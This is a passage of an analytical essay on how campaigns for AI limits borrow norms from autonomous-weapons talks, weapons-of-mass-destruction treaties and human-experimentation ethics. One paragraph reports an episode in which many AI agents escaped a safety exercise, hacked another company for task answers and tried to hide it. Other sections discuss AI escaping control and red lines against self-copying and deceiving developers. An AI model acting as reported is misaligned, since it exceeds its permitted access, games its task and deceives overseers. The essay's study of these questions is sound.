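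The consensus rule does not explain everything either, since the laser protocol passed under the same rule. The obvious difference is what the powerful members wanted. The United States had decided before the Vienna conference that it could do without blinding lasers. Neither the United States nor Russia has decided that it can do without autonomy in weapons, which is becoming more useful to armies every year. Rosert and Sauer suggested avoiding the veto by voting, which the convention does not forbid. In 2026 the members could not agree on their rules of procedure at all, so that reform now looks further off.

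The fit of the argument explains more about what governments have been discussing. For over a decade, campaigners said that autonomous weapons would break the existing laws of war, and the experts' new task is largely to spell out how those laws apply. During the conference, delegates hedged the proposed protocol until it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Russia and the United States pushed for this, but the argument from distinction made it easy for them. A campaign based mainly on dignity or control would have been asking for something the law plainly lacks. It might also have found fewer supporters, since governments are more willing to restate an old rule than to accept a new one. Rosert and Sauer say their comparison cannot rank the causes, and three cases would be too few to do so.

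One of their conclusions is now out of date. In 2020 they advised against taking the subject outside the CCW, as the opponents of mines and cluster munitions had done, because too few governments were supportive and none was leading. They estimated that a new norm needs the support of about a third of the world's states. Ninety-eight states, half of the total, now support one, and Ireland and Austria seem willing to lead. Løvold concludes that serious governments will now have to go outside the CCW.

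Nihon Jiji Shimbun argues against that from a Japanese point of view. A treaty binds only those who join, and with Russia and North Korea opposed and China abstaining, it would restrict Japan but none of its neighbours. Finland and the Baltic states came to think the same about mines.

### Borrowing from human control

Nobody in Geneva argued openly for weapons beyond human control. The governments that refused to negotiate had accepted a report in September under which people would stay in command and responsible, and the dispute was over whether to make this a legal duty. Human control is not yet law, but it is hard to oppose in public, and advocates in other fields have begun to use it, as the parties to the nuclear ban treaty did in December. According to the ICRC (2026), its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that people must stay in control of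 how wars are fought, whatever weapons or technology they use.

Six days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, extended the idea from weapons to AI in general, calling on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

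The comparison with weapons can only be an analogy, because no rule about the use of force covers a company training a model. In both cases, people hand over decisions and may be unable to take them back. But control of a weapon means that somebody decides on a particular attack, which is a poor model for controlling an AI that improves itself. Control of such an AI would have to mean that people can still understand, correct and stop it, perhaps after it has become more capable than they are.

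The borrowed reason would limit the compact too, because a norm of human control permits any system that stays under control, however powerful. People who think nobody should build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) would need a different reason. The norm is also open to the kind of reply the campaign met over distinction. A company can answer the complaint that no human is in charge by appointing one, and regulators will then have to judge whether that person understands enough to refuse.

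Britain has also not been eager to make human control binding for autonomous weapons, where the idea is most developed. It was not among the fifty states that asked in October for a mandate to negotiate on these weapons.

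## AI and weapons of mass destruction

The norm of human control is new, and governments still disagree about what it requires. Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI have turned to the older and firmer prohibitions on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Some advocates apply an existing ban when they say that nobody may use AI to design a nerve agent, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids developing nerve agents by any method. Others argue by analogy that advanced AI is itself as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal and needs comparable rules.

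Speakers often treat a ban on AI-designed nerve agents and the comparison of AI to nuclear arsenals as one argument, though a listener can easily accept the first and reject the second. A law against helping terrorists make anthrax would still allow a company to build a superintelligence that refuses to discuss anthrax.

### Making banned weapons with AI

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, "or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". The other four red lines bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking undue power, carrying out serious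 cyberattacks on their own, or deceiving their makers about any of this. Senior Chinese officials met the scientists on the second day and were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

The scientists cited treaties only for the red line on weapons, since there were none to cite for self-copying or power-seeking machines. They also opened with a looser comparison, recalling that scientists and governments had worked together in the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe. This is a precedent for cooperation, but it does not show which existing rules AI might break.

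Even the red line on weapons goes a little beyond existing law. An AI system can't violate a convention, because only states are parties to it. The chemical convention forbids its members to develop chemical weapons, or to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do so, and obliges them to make the same conduct a crime at home. A government that designed a nerve agent with a chatbot would break the convention just as it would without one, and a private chemist who did so would break the law in any country that has carried out its obligations. The company that supplied the chatbot would be harder to prosecute, because it sold a general-purpose product and prosecutors would usually have to show that it knew what the customer was doing. The Beijing scientists wanted to put a duty on developers too, by requiring them to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the red lines.

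Some recent laws create part of that duty. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including "expert-level assistance" in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same danger as one of four that developers should examine. Both texts cover how companies should manage the risk, and neither bans models that carry it. Both also list the loss of human control over AI as a separate danger, so their drafters evidently saw no need to describe it as a kind of weapon.

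Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind forbid customers from using their models to make weapons of mass destruction, and each has published a framework that ties extra safeguards to what a model can do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* treats these frameworks as early versions of red lines. It reports that in 2025 Anthropic rated the risk of biological misuse from its newest models as medium, and OpenAI rated its own as high. Anthropic tightened its protections that May because of this risk. Companies have been less willing to act on their broader promises to stop development if it becomes too dangerous, and critics in Congress now quote those promises back at them, much as campaigners once did to the British over cluster munitions.

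The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the chemical convention, asked 15 experts from 14 countries to study AI during 2025. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they found that software that plans chemical syntheses could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a toxic chemical. They were also concerned about automated laboratories that customers can run remotely. Making a nerve agent has always taken practical skill learned at the bench, and inspectors look for signs of that skill. Those signs may change if robots supply the skill instead. The experts proposed a list of warning signs of misuse to share with the convention's members.

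They also recommended that the OPCW explore AI tools for finding new routes to known chemical weapons, especially from uncontrolled ingredients, so that it can prepare for them. Read literally, the Beijing red line might forbid an AI system capable of this. The same problem arises with the Global Call's example of a red line, which would prohibit deploying AI that "facilitate[s]" the development of weapons of mass destruction. The chemical convention avoids the problem by regulating chemicals according to their purpose, so members may make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks. A rule based on an AI system's capabilities, regardless of who uses it, would need a similar exception for defence, and someone would have to decide who qualifies.

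These are drafting problems. Nobody in the debate defends a right to use AI to design nerve gas, and the burden of proof already falls on anyone who opposes a prohibition, as advocates want.

### What the appeals about AI itself borrow

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a 22-word statement signed by many leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories called for preventing human extinction by AI to be "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They gave AI risk the same priority as these problems but did not invoke a prohibition. Governments work hard to prevent pandemics, for example, but have no norm in this area that an AI company could break. The executives could therefore sign the statement and continue building AI, which they did.

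The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the sentence was meant to open up discussion and show how many experts were worried. The accompanying publicity was bolder. The headline of the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". The precedent is awkward because those scientists went on to build the bomb. In June 1945 several of them urged the American government not to use it on Japan without warning, but the government did not follow their advice.

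In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) replied that a global priority ought to be among the most important and urgent problems people face, and doubted that extinction from AI was one of them. A government could answer that it has more than one priority, but the critics were right that the signatories were asking for extinction from AI to be ranked among the most important and urgent problems.

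Campaigners launched the Global Call in September 2025, as the UN General Assembly's session opened, and asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Over 300 prominent people have signed it. Its organisers use the weapons treaties mainly as evidence that agreement is possible. They point out that rivals negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, and that inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared chemical stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. They also cite the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons, which went ahead without the great powers, and suggest an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The campaign endorses no particular red line. As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any, and Britain's proposed compact was still only a plan for 2027.

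One signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, is a Turkish diplomat who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018 and accepted its Nobel Peace Prize in 2013. He says on the site that people have a "vital common interest" in preventing AI from doing serious and perhaps irreversible damage, but he doesn't compare AI with nerve gas. The campaign gains some of the chemical ban's authority from his name and former title, without anyone having to argue that the two cases are alike. Readers may well find this persuasive, but it gives supporters and opponents no argument to debate.

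The statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released on 22 October 2025 is the first of these appeals to call for a prohibition. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The text, given in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), calls for nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement does not mention weapons, and its prohibition is conditional, whereas the chemical convention bans chemical weapons permanently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

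The signatories again provide the link to weapons. Beatrice Fihn led the campaign against nuclear weapons when it won its Nobel Prize. Jon Wolfsthal worked on arms control in Barack Obama's White House, and Mike Mullen was once the highest-ranking American military officer. Wolfsthal signed because he thinks nobody should release a technology that might be smarter and faster than people, and as lethal, until its makers know that it cannot escape their control.

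*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that sets its clauses beside those of earlier agreements and explains where they differ. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-armed members promise not to pass the weapons on or help others acquire them. In the draft, every member promises not to develop superintelligence "by any means". The paper explains that the older treaty contains an existing threat, while the draft is meant to prevent one from arising. It adds that the draft must be strong enough to prevent people from making superintelligence by accident, a problem that nuclear negotiators never had. It also quotes the ban in the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons against transferring them to any state or private group.

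The drafters acknowledge the mixed record of their model, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has probably kept down the number of nuclear-armed states, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Four failures in half a century may count as success for a treaty on nuclear weapons, but the same record would be disastrous for superintelligence if, as the drafters fear, a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone.

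Advocates can also borrow the methods of arms control without stigmatising AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the 1922 naval treaty, the 1972 limits on missile defence and the later cuts to long-range nuclear weapons. The governments that signed those agreements still considered battleships and missiles respectable. They wanted fewer of them, or wanted the other side to have fewer, and arranged ways to check. Such an agreement doesn't need a taboo, but it lasts only as long as each side finds it useful.

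Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most severe proposal on 3 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligence in the United States, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules, and have that agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", and offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors call similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The resemblance is rough, since federal law sets a 20-year maximum for helping a terrorist group's nuclear programme but a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon.

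The sponsors borrow the seriousness of the crime and also use the argument about existing weapons. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, warns that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, and that such bioweapons might kill tens of millions. This warning supports the pause and the proposed agency better than it supports the ban, because a system could help create a virus long before it surpassed people at everything else. The bill's full text was not yet public when it was announced, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how many members of Congress would support it. The bill has not become law.

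### How far the likeness goes

All these comparisons depend on scale. If the people warning of extinction are right, superintelligence is more dangerous than any weapon. But diplomats who discussed the atomic bomb in the 1940s had seen what it did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas extinction from AI is a forecast on which experts disagree widely. A forecast can be enough to motivate a ban. Governments banned poison gas in 1925 partly because they feared gas raids from the air, which no city had yet suffered. The ban was easier to win because soldiers all over Europe had been gassed in the trenches and could imagine such raids.

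An AI that escaped human control would be indiscriminate in the everyday sense, since it would endanger its makers along with everyone else. The legal rule of distinction is harder to apply because it governs attacks, and a company training a model is not attacking anyone.

On loss of control, the best comparison is with biological weapons. Unlike a nuclear warhead, a contagious disease multiplies and may spread back to the country that released it. Richard Nixon gave this as a reason for giving up biological weapons in 1969, saying that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The Beijing red line against systems that copy themselves addresses much the same danger. Some evidence of that danger came in July 2026, when, according to Axios, over a thousand of OpenAI's agents got out of a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers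 for their assignment, and tried to hide it. Sanders's office says OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. The episode makes it hard to argue that developers always control their systems. It is weaker evidence that they could lose control permanently, and it did far less damage than an epidemic would.

The comparison with weapons is weakest on intent. Engineers design warheads to destroy things, while AI companies design models to be useful and make money. The Chemical Weapons Convention depends heavily on purpose, because chlorine disinfects water and is a weapon only when someone means to use it as one. By that test, a laboratory that accidentally built something lethal while trying to cure diseases would have done nothing wrong, yet this is the kind of case that concerns people who worry about losing control of AI.

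The civilian benefits of AI make this worse. The weapons treaties allow peaceful uses, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members help with nuclear energy. That works because inspectors can tell peaceful uses from military ones reasonably well. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5%, and bombs need around 90%. But the same AI model may design both a vaccine and a virus. The Future of Life Institute proposes to separate controllable tools for medicine or energy from superintelligence, which it says nobody needs. Some companies think superintelligence will produce the best medicines, so asking them to stop demands a much larger sacrifice than armies made by giving up landmines.

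Advocates also disagree about where the category begins. Sanders and Casar would count a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The Future of Life Institute means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, a far higher bar. Models on sale in 2026 already match skilled people at many tasks, so a prosecutor might think some of them meet the bill's definition. Sanders and Casar add an alternative test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what people fear but very hard to establish safely. The Beijing scientists suggested registering models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models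 with less of it.

Advocates who compare AI to weapons of mass destruction have no victims to show. Photographs from Hiroshima, and of Kurdish families gassed at Halabja in 1988, did more for the bans on nuclear and chemical weapons than any definition could. The ban on blinding lasers shows that a ban can come before the injuries if everyone can imagine them, but people differ greatly in what they imagine superintelligence would do. AI-assisted bioterrorism is easier to picture because its victims would look like those of any other plague.

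Whether inspectors could verify an AI agreement depends on whether they arrive before or after a model is trained. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies make the chips. Enriching uranium likewise needs conspicuous plants and rare equipment. A trained model, however, is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, so it is more like a flask of bacteria. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. This may be why advocates nearly always propose an institution modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, even when the danger they describe is much like a germ.

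### Weapons that nobody had invented yet

The UN has a definition of weapons of mass destruction that was written with future inventions in mind. In 1947 the Security Council set up a Commission for Conventional Armaments, while a separate body dealt with atomic energy. The commission had to decide which weapons to leave out. TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date* reported a proposal from an American adviser, Franklin Lindsay, to cover "any instrument or invention" that could do as much harm to people and property as a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. As written, his proposal would include a dangerous AI.

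The commission chose narrower terms. Its August 1948 definition, quoted in UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), covers atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the others on the list. UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979) confirms that the members expected new types to appear.

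So a new invention counts as a weapon of mass destruction only if it is comparable in destructive effect and is a weapon. An AI that a government built to shut down an enemy's hospitals, water and power might meet both conditions if it killed enough people. A superintelligence that was built for research and killed people because nobody could control it would meet only the first.

A lawyer might argue that a superintelligence could count as a weapon because people can turn ordinary things into weapons, as the hijackers of September 2001 did with airliners. The hijackers meant to kill, so the argument would cover someone who deliberately used a superintelligence to attack an enemy. It would not cover the accident that most worries the people who want a ban, just as an airliner that crashes by accident is not classed as a weapon. The lawyer could also argue that the AI itself supplies the intent,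 which would make it both weapon and attacker. That may describe the danger well, but the diplomats who defined weapons of mass destruction in 1948 were describing things that armies use.

Al Mauroni, who worked on American policy towards these weapons for four decades, would set a higher standard than the UN's. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he suggests that a weapon of mass destruction must be a weapon capable of killing, be able to cause mass casualties at a single moment and place, and be on a list that governments have agreed. A gradual loss of control over AI would fail at least two of these tests.

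Even if AI fit the 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction perfectly, this would achieve less than advocates might hope, because the definition doesn't prohibit anything. The commission wrote it to divide work between committees. Governments needed separate treaties, decades later, to outlaw possession of biological and chemical weapons, and the nuclear powers still have their arsenals. In the 1970s the Soviet Union proposed a general ban on new weapons of mass destruction, but it was never adopted. Western governments preferred to deal with each new weapon individually, if and when it appeared. Governments have not agreed on any additions to the definition's list of weapons since 1948. Still, the definition gives advocates a respectable reason to raise AI in disarmament meetings, where future weapons have been on the agenda for decades.

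### Fentanyl and the stretching of the label

On 15 December 2025 President Trump designated illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, a weapon of mass destruction. The order, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025), calls the drug "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and notes that two milligrams can kill. The designation also covers the main chemicals traffickers use to make the drug.

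The comparison has some merit. *When Is a Drug a Weapon?* (Del Terzo and Dunne, 2025) points out that a kilogram of fentanyl contains about half a million lethal doses, and that synthetic opioids killed roughly 73,000 Americans in 2023. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a related drug into a Moscow theatre to subdue hostage-takers, and killed more than 110 hostages. A commission created by Congress has said that illicit opioids have the effect of "a slow-motion weapon of mass destruction". Campaigners used almost the same words about landmines in the 1990s.

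American law has at least four definitions of "weapon of mass destruction", according to Del Terzo and Dunne. Some go by the type of weapon and others by the number of people it could hurt. The main criminal statute sets no minimum number of victims, so prosecutors have used it against people with pipe bombs. For chemicals, however, it requires a weapon "designed or intended" to cause death or serious injury. Fentanyl fits that definition poorly, because chemists developed it as a painkiller and dealers want their customers to stay alive. An AI company accused under such a definition would have a stronger version of the same defence, because its product is legal.

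An executive order cannot change a statute, but Trump's order labelling fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction directed the defence secretary and the attorney general to consider whether the military should help enforce the law against fentanyl, under a provision for emergencies involving such weapons. Courts might also allow the government to confiscate traffickers' property permanently on this basis. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) warned of militarised policing and abusive military action. Linking fentanyl to the norm against weapons of mass destruction contributed emergency powers but very little stigma, because people already condemned fentanyl dealers.

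Experts whom PolitiFact consulted were divided over designating fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution thought the designation plausible because of the number of deaths and because many users do not know what they are taking. Brendan Green, a political scientist in Cincinnati, said that given the term's history it was "not even close to reasonable". *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?*, a Brookings analysis, warned that if governments routinely made such designations, they could end up with "diluted controls" on the real weapons.

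Mauroni, writing before the order, gives an example of dilution. Between 2009 and 2012, Pentagon officials began to treat emerging infectious diseases as weapons of mass destruction. They got no extra money for this, so they moved funds from existing programmes to disease surveillance, and nearly two dozen defence projects shrank or ended. Mauroni puts American spending on countering such weapons at about $10 billion a year, compared with $44.5 billion for drug control, and sees no sense in using the smaller budget to supplement the larger one. He is defending his own field's budget, but the earlier diversion of funds supports his argument.

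The fentanyl order shows that a president can attach the label "weapon of mass destruction" to something very unlike a bomb. This should probably discourage advocates of AI rules, because one official can remove a label that another applied by decree, and each new use makes it sound more like an ordinary term of abuse. The label also has a bad history as a reason for using force. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

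### Arms races, secrecy and privileged owners

A defence official who hears AI compared with the atomic bomb may conclude that his country should get AI before its rivals do. Roughly the same thing happened with the bomb itself. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and the warning helped to start the American programme. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to build AI as capable as people. A year later Trump compared a new government programme for AI in science with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The comparison is evidently just as useful to people who want to speed up AI development, though neither document shows that safety campaigners gave anyone the idea, since rivalry with China would have been enough.

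Advocates can answer that the owner of an atomic bomb can control it and so gains an advantage, whereas nobody would gain from racing to build a superintelligence that nobody can control. This is a good reply for anyone who believes that control would fail. But it gives up the comparison with a weapon, because it depends on superintelligence being useless as one. An official who thinks his own engineers could keep control will not be persuaded, and will conclude only that superintelligence would be enormously valuable.

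Comparing AI to nuclear weapons also raises a worry about secrecy. After the Second World War, the United States made nearly everything about atomic weapons secret by law, including what private scientists might work out for themselves. If governments treated AI the same way, outside researchers would find it harder to discover whether models were safe. Some secrecy is sensible, such as keeping instructions for making a virus off the internet. But the Beijing scientists asked for registration, independent audits and shared safety research, which all need more openness than a weapons laboratory usually allows. Chemical disarmament is a more encouraging precedent, because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks and plants to inspectors from other countries.

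The nuclear model also has a reputation for unfairness, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. India refused to join because of this unequal treatment, and resentment of it helped produce the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. An AI treaty on this model could let the United States and China keep their most advanced systems while poorer countries promised never to build any.

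The superintelligence agreement avoids the worst of this inequality by binding every member equally. It can do so because no country yet has a superintelligence to give up, which is the best argument for acting early. Inequality would return in other forms, however, because the countries with the most chips and the strongest intelligence services would do most of the checking and keep their lead in whatever AI stayed legal. Members would also promise to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to stop development in countries outside the agreement, a promise the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not contain. The clause makes sense if one uncontrolled system anywhere could kill everyone. But a government that had declined to join might remember the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was justified partly by claims about weapons of mass destruction, and might read the clause as permission for others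 to coerce it.

### What the guardians of the treaties think

The OPCW has accepted that AI could help people make chemical weapons but has gone no further. Its experts chose to concentrate on matters relevant to the chemical convention "rather than on speculative or long-term technological possibilities", which excludes superintelligence. They see both risk and opportunity in AI, and several of their recommendations are about using it to process declarations or train inspectors. The OPCW also hopes to install its own secure chatbot, so it is unlikely to call AI a weapon of mass destruction. The Global Call's organisers reasonably cite the OPCW's work on misuse as a possible basis for red lines, although the OPCW's experts proposed monitoring and training, not a new prohibition. Üzümcü signed the Call as a former head of the OPCW, and his signature doesn't commit the organisation.

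The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable body to take a position. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to try out a scientific advisory body for the convention, using AI as the trial topic. The experts discussed how AI might affect biological security and asked for a continuous review of those effects. They too were concerned with the weapons the convention already covers.

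The IAEA comes up more often than either, because many people want to copy it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by it. Such an agency could copy the IAEA's methods without IAEA inspectors agreeing that AI resembles a bomb. The people from the nuclear field who have publicly supported limits on superintelligence, such as Fihn and Wolfsthal, have done so as individuals. The open resistance to widening the category of weapons of mass destruction has come from specialists like Mauroni, over the inclusion of fentanyl. They would have at least as much reason to object to including AI, which would bring a far larger industry into their small field.

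Groups worried about extinction from AI have noticed that diplomats will discuss AI in connection with weapons they already ban. The AiXist Consortium (2025), which works on existential risks from AI and has signed the Global Call, addressed members of the Chemical Weapons Convention in late 2025. It welcomed the growing attention to AI and listed the OPCW's expert group, a conference in Morocco on AI and the convention, and a German conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction.

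## AI, human experimentation and human cloning

One weakness of comparing AI to weapons is that AI companies are not trying to hurt anyone. Comparing it to human experimentation avoids this problem, because the rule against experimenting on people without their consent applies to well-meaning researchers too. A doctor who secretly tries a new drug on patients breaks the rule even if the drug cures them. Some critics of AI companies argue that building or releasing dangerous AI is an experiment on everyone alive, conducted without their consent. Others point to human cloning, which many governments outlawed before anyone had cloned a person.

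### The rule on consent

In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 of the 23 defendants in a trial of Nazi doctors and officials, some of whom had frozen, infected or suffocated concentration-camp prisoners in experiments. The judgment listed ten conditions for a permissible experiment, now known as the Nuremberg Code. It begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." Subjects must not be forced or deceived, must know the experiment's purpose and hazards, and may leave it. The fifth condition forbids any experiment that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," where the doctors running it are also subjects.

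The judges overstated existing agreement when they presented these conditions as principles that everyone already accepted. Their main expert, the physiologist Andrew Ivy, had drafted similar rules for the American Medical Association, which adopted them only in December 1946, the month the trial opened. The defence pointed out that American doctors had infected prisoners in Illinois with malaria during the war. Germany itself had better precedents. A Prussian minister had told hospitals to obtain consent in 1900, after a dermatologist injected women with serum from syphilis patients without asking them, and national guidelines followed in 1931. The judges strengthened a new rule by describing it as an old one, as the diplomats who drafted the gas protocol of 1925 had done.

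Many doctors regarded the Nuremberg Code as a rule for Nazis and paid it little attention. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki turned its main ideas into guidance for ordinary doctors in 1964, and a 1975 revision added review by an independent committee. In the United States, the decisive scandal came in 1972, when a reporter revealed that the Public Health Service had left about 400 black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for up to forty years to study the disease. Congress set up a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 based research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Federal rules now require a review board to approve most government-funded research on people before it begins.

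The requirement for consent is no longer quite as absolute as the judges made it sound. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025), on research into problems such as misinformation, accepts that researchers may sometimes proceed without consent when the public interest is at stake. It also notes that people in online studies often do not know they are taking part. But researchers who want an exception have to justify it to somebody, and critics of AI companies would like those companies to bear the same burden.

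### Guinea pigs

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told an audience at the Technical University of Berlin on 6 November 2026, "We are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment." He said a dozen people were running it. According to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, he contrasted AI with aviation, construction and medicines, where companies must demonstrate safety to independent evaluators. AI companies still do much of their own safety evaluation.

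The word "experiment" was already familiar in this debate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Bengio signed it. The experiments in its title were training runs. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has used the word more loosely. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, a summary of a panel discussion, reports that he described AI as a massive historical experiment whose results may take decades or centuries to appear.

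Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, is angrier and more interested in democracy. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, published in September 2026, Torres accuses AI companies of a form of tyranny because they are building superintelligence "without the permission or consent of the people". Torres asks readers to imagine the head of a Toronto fertiliser company announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The police would presumably intervene. An earlier Truthdig essay, *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, makes the same point with a neighbour who experiments with combustible chemicals in a block of flats.

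Torres's comparisons rely on what the companies' leaders believe, so a reader can see something wrong without accepting any forecast of doom. If the executives think they may kill everyone, they are behaving recklessly even if they are mistaken. This makes it important to report their beliefs correctly, but Torres overstates at least one. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Torres presents that figure as the chance that AI might kill everyone.

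The argument these critics share, set out in full, runs roughly as follows:

1. Building or releasing very powerful AI is an experiment.
2. Everyone is a subject of it, because everyone could be harmed.
3. Nobody may run a dangerous experiment on people who have not consented.
4. People have not consented to this one.
5. So nobody may build or release such AI.

Bengio's proposals stop well short of that conclusion. He wants independent oversight and a coalition of countries to steer the technology. Although he draws on the indignation behind the Nuremberg Code, his remedy is closer to the way governments license medicines.

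### Is a product launch an experiment?

American research rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Selling a chatbot does not obviously qualify. But companies do learn from their customers, and OpenAI has long defended releasing its models in stages partly because real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss, which is close to admitting that each release is a trial. Training a superintelligence fits the definition less well, since the company would not be doing it to find out whether people survive.

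The Nuremberg judges condemned doctors for exposing prisoners to terrible harm and for using them as research material. The first complaint applies much more than the second to an AI company that might cause a catastrophe by accident. But if the objection is only that the company imposes a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it, calling this an "experiment" adds little, and pollution law deals with such risks more directly.

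In 2014, Facebook learned that people treat an experiment very differently from a product. For a week in January 2012, the company had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors with ties to Cornell University then measured the positive and negative words in the users' own posts. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by about 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by about 0.04 points. The researchers concluded that emotions spread through social networks without face-to-face contact.

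The effect was tiny, but the experiment provoked a strong reaction. Newspapers reported that Facebook had manipulated people's moods, and a privacy group complained to the American consumer regulator. The article had stated that users gave informed consent when they accepted the company's data policy, but reporters found that Facebook had added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. Cornell's review board had decided that it didn't need to examine the study because Facebook had collected the data. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern but conceded that a private company had no duty to follow the federal rules.

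Critics who claimed that the existing rule applied to Facebook were wrong about the law in most of the United States. Two law professors thought they had found an exception in Maryland, which extends the federal rules to all research on people, but the state brought no case. Still, the public recognised the norm that the critics invoked. Kramer apologised for the way the article had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused. In October 2014 Facebook announced an internal review panel, extra scrutiny for studies of sensitive subjects, and training for its researchers. The company chose the reviewers and gave users no new right to refuse to take part in studies.

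The dating site OkCupid responded that summer by boasting about its own experiments, including one in which it told badly matched couples that they were well matched. Its founder Christian Rudder argued that every website experiments on its users, since that is how websites work. This was an excuse, but he had noticed something odd about the norm, since Facebook's software was already deciding which posts people saw and hardly anyone had objected. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues later found in surveys that people often disapprove of comparing two policies in a trial even when they would accept either policy for everyone. A company that wants to avoid trouble could conclude that it should change its product for everybody without measuring the effects.

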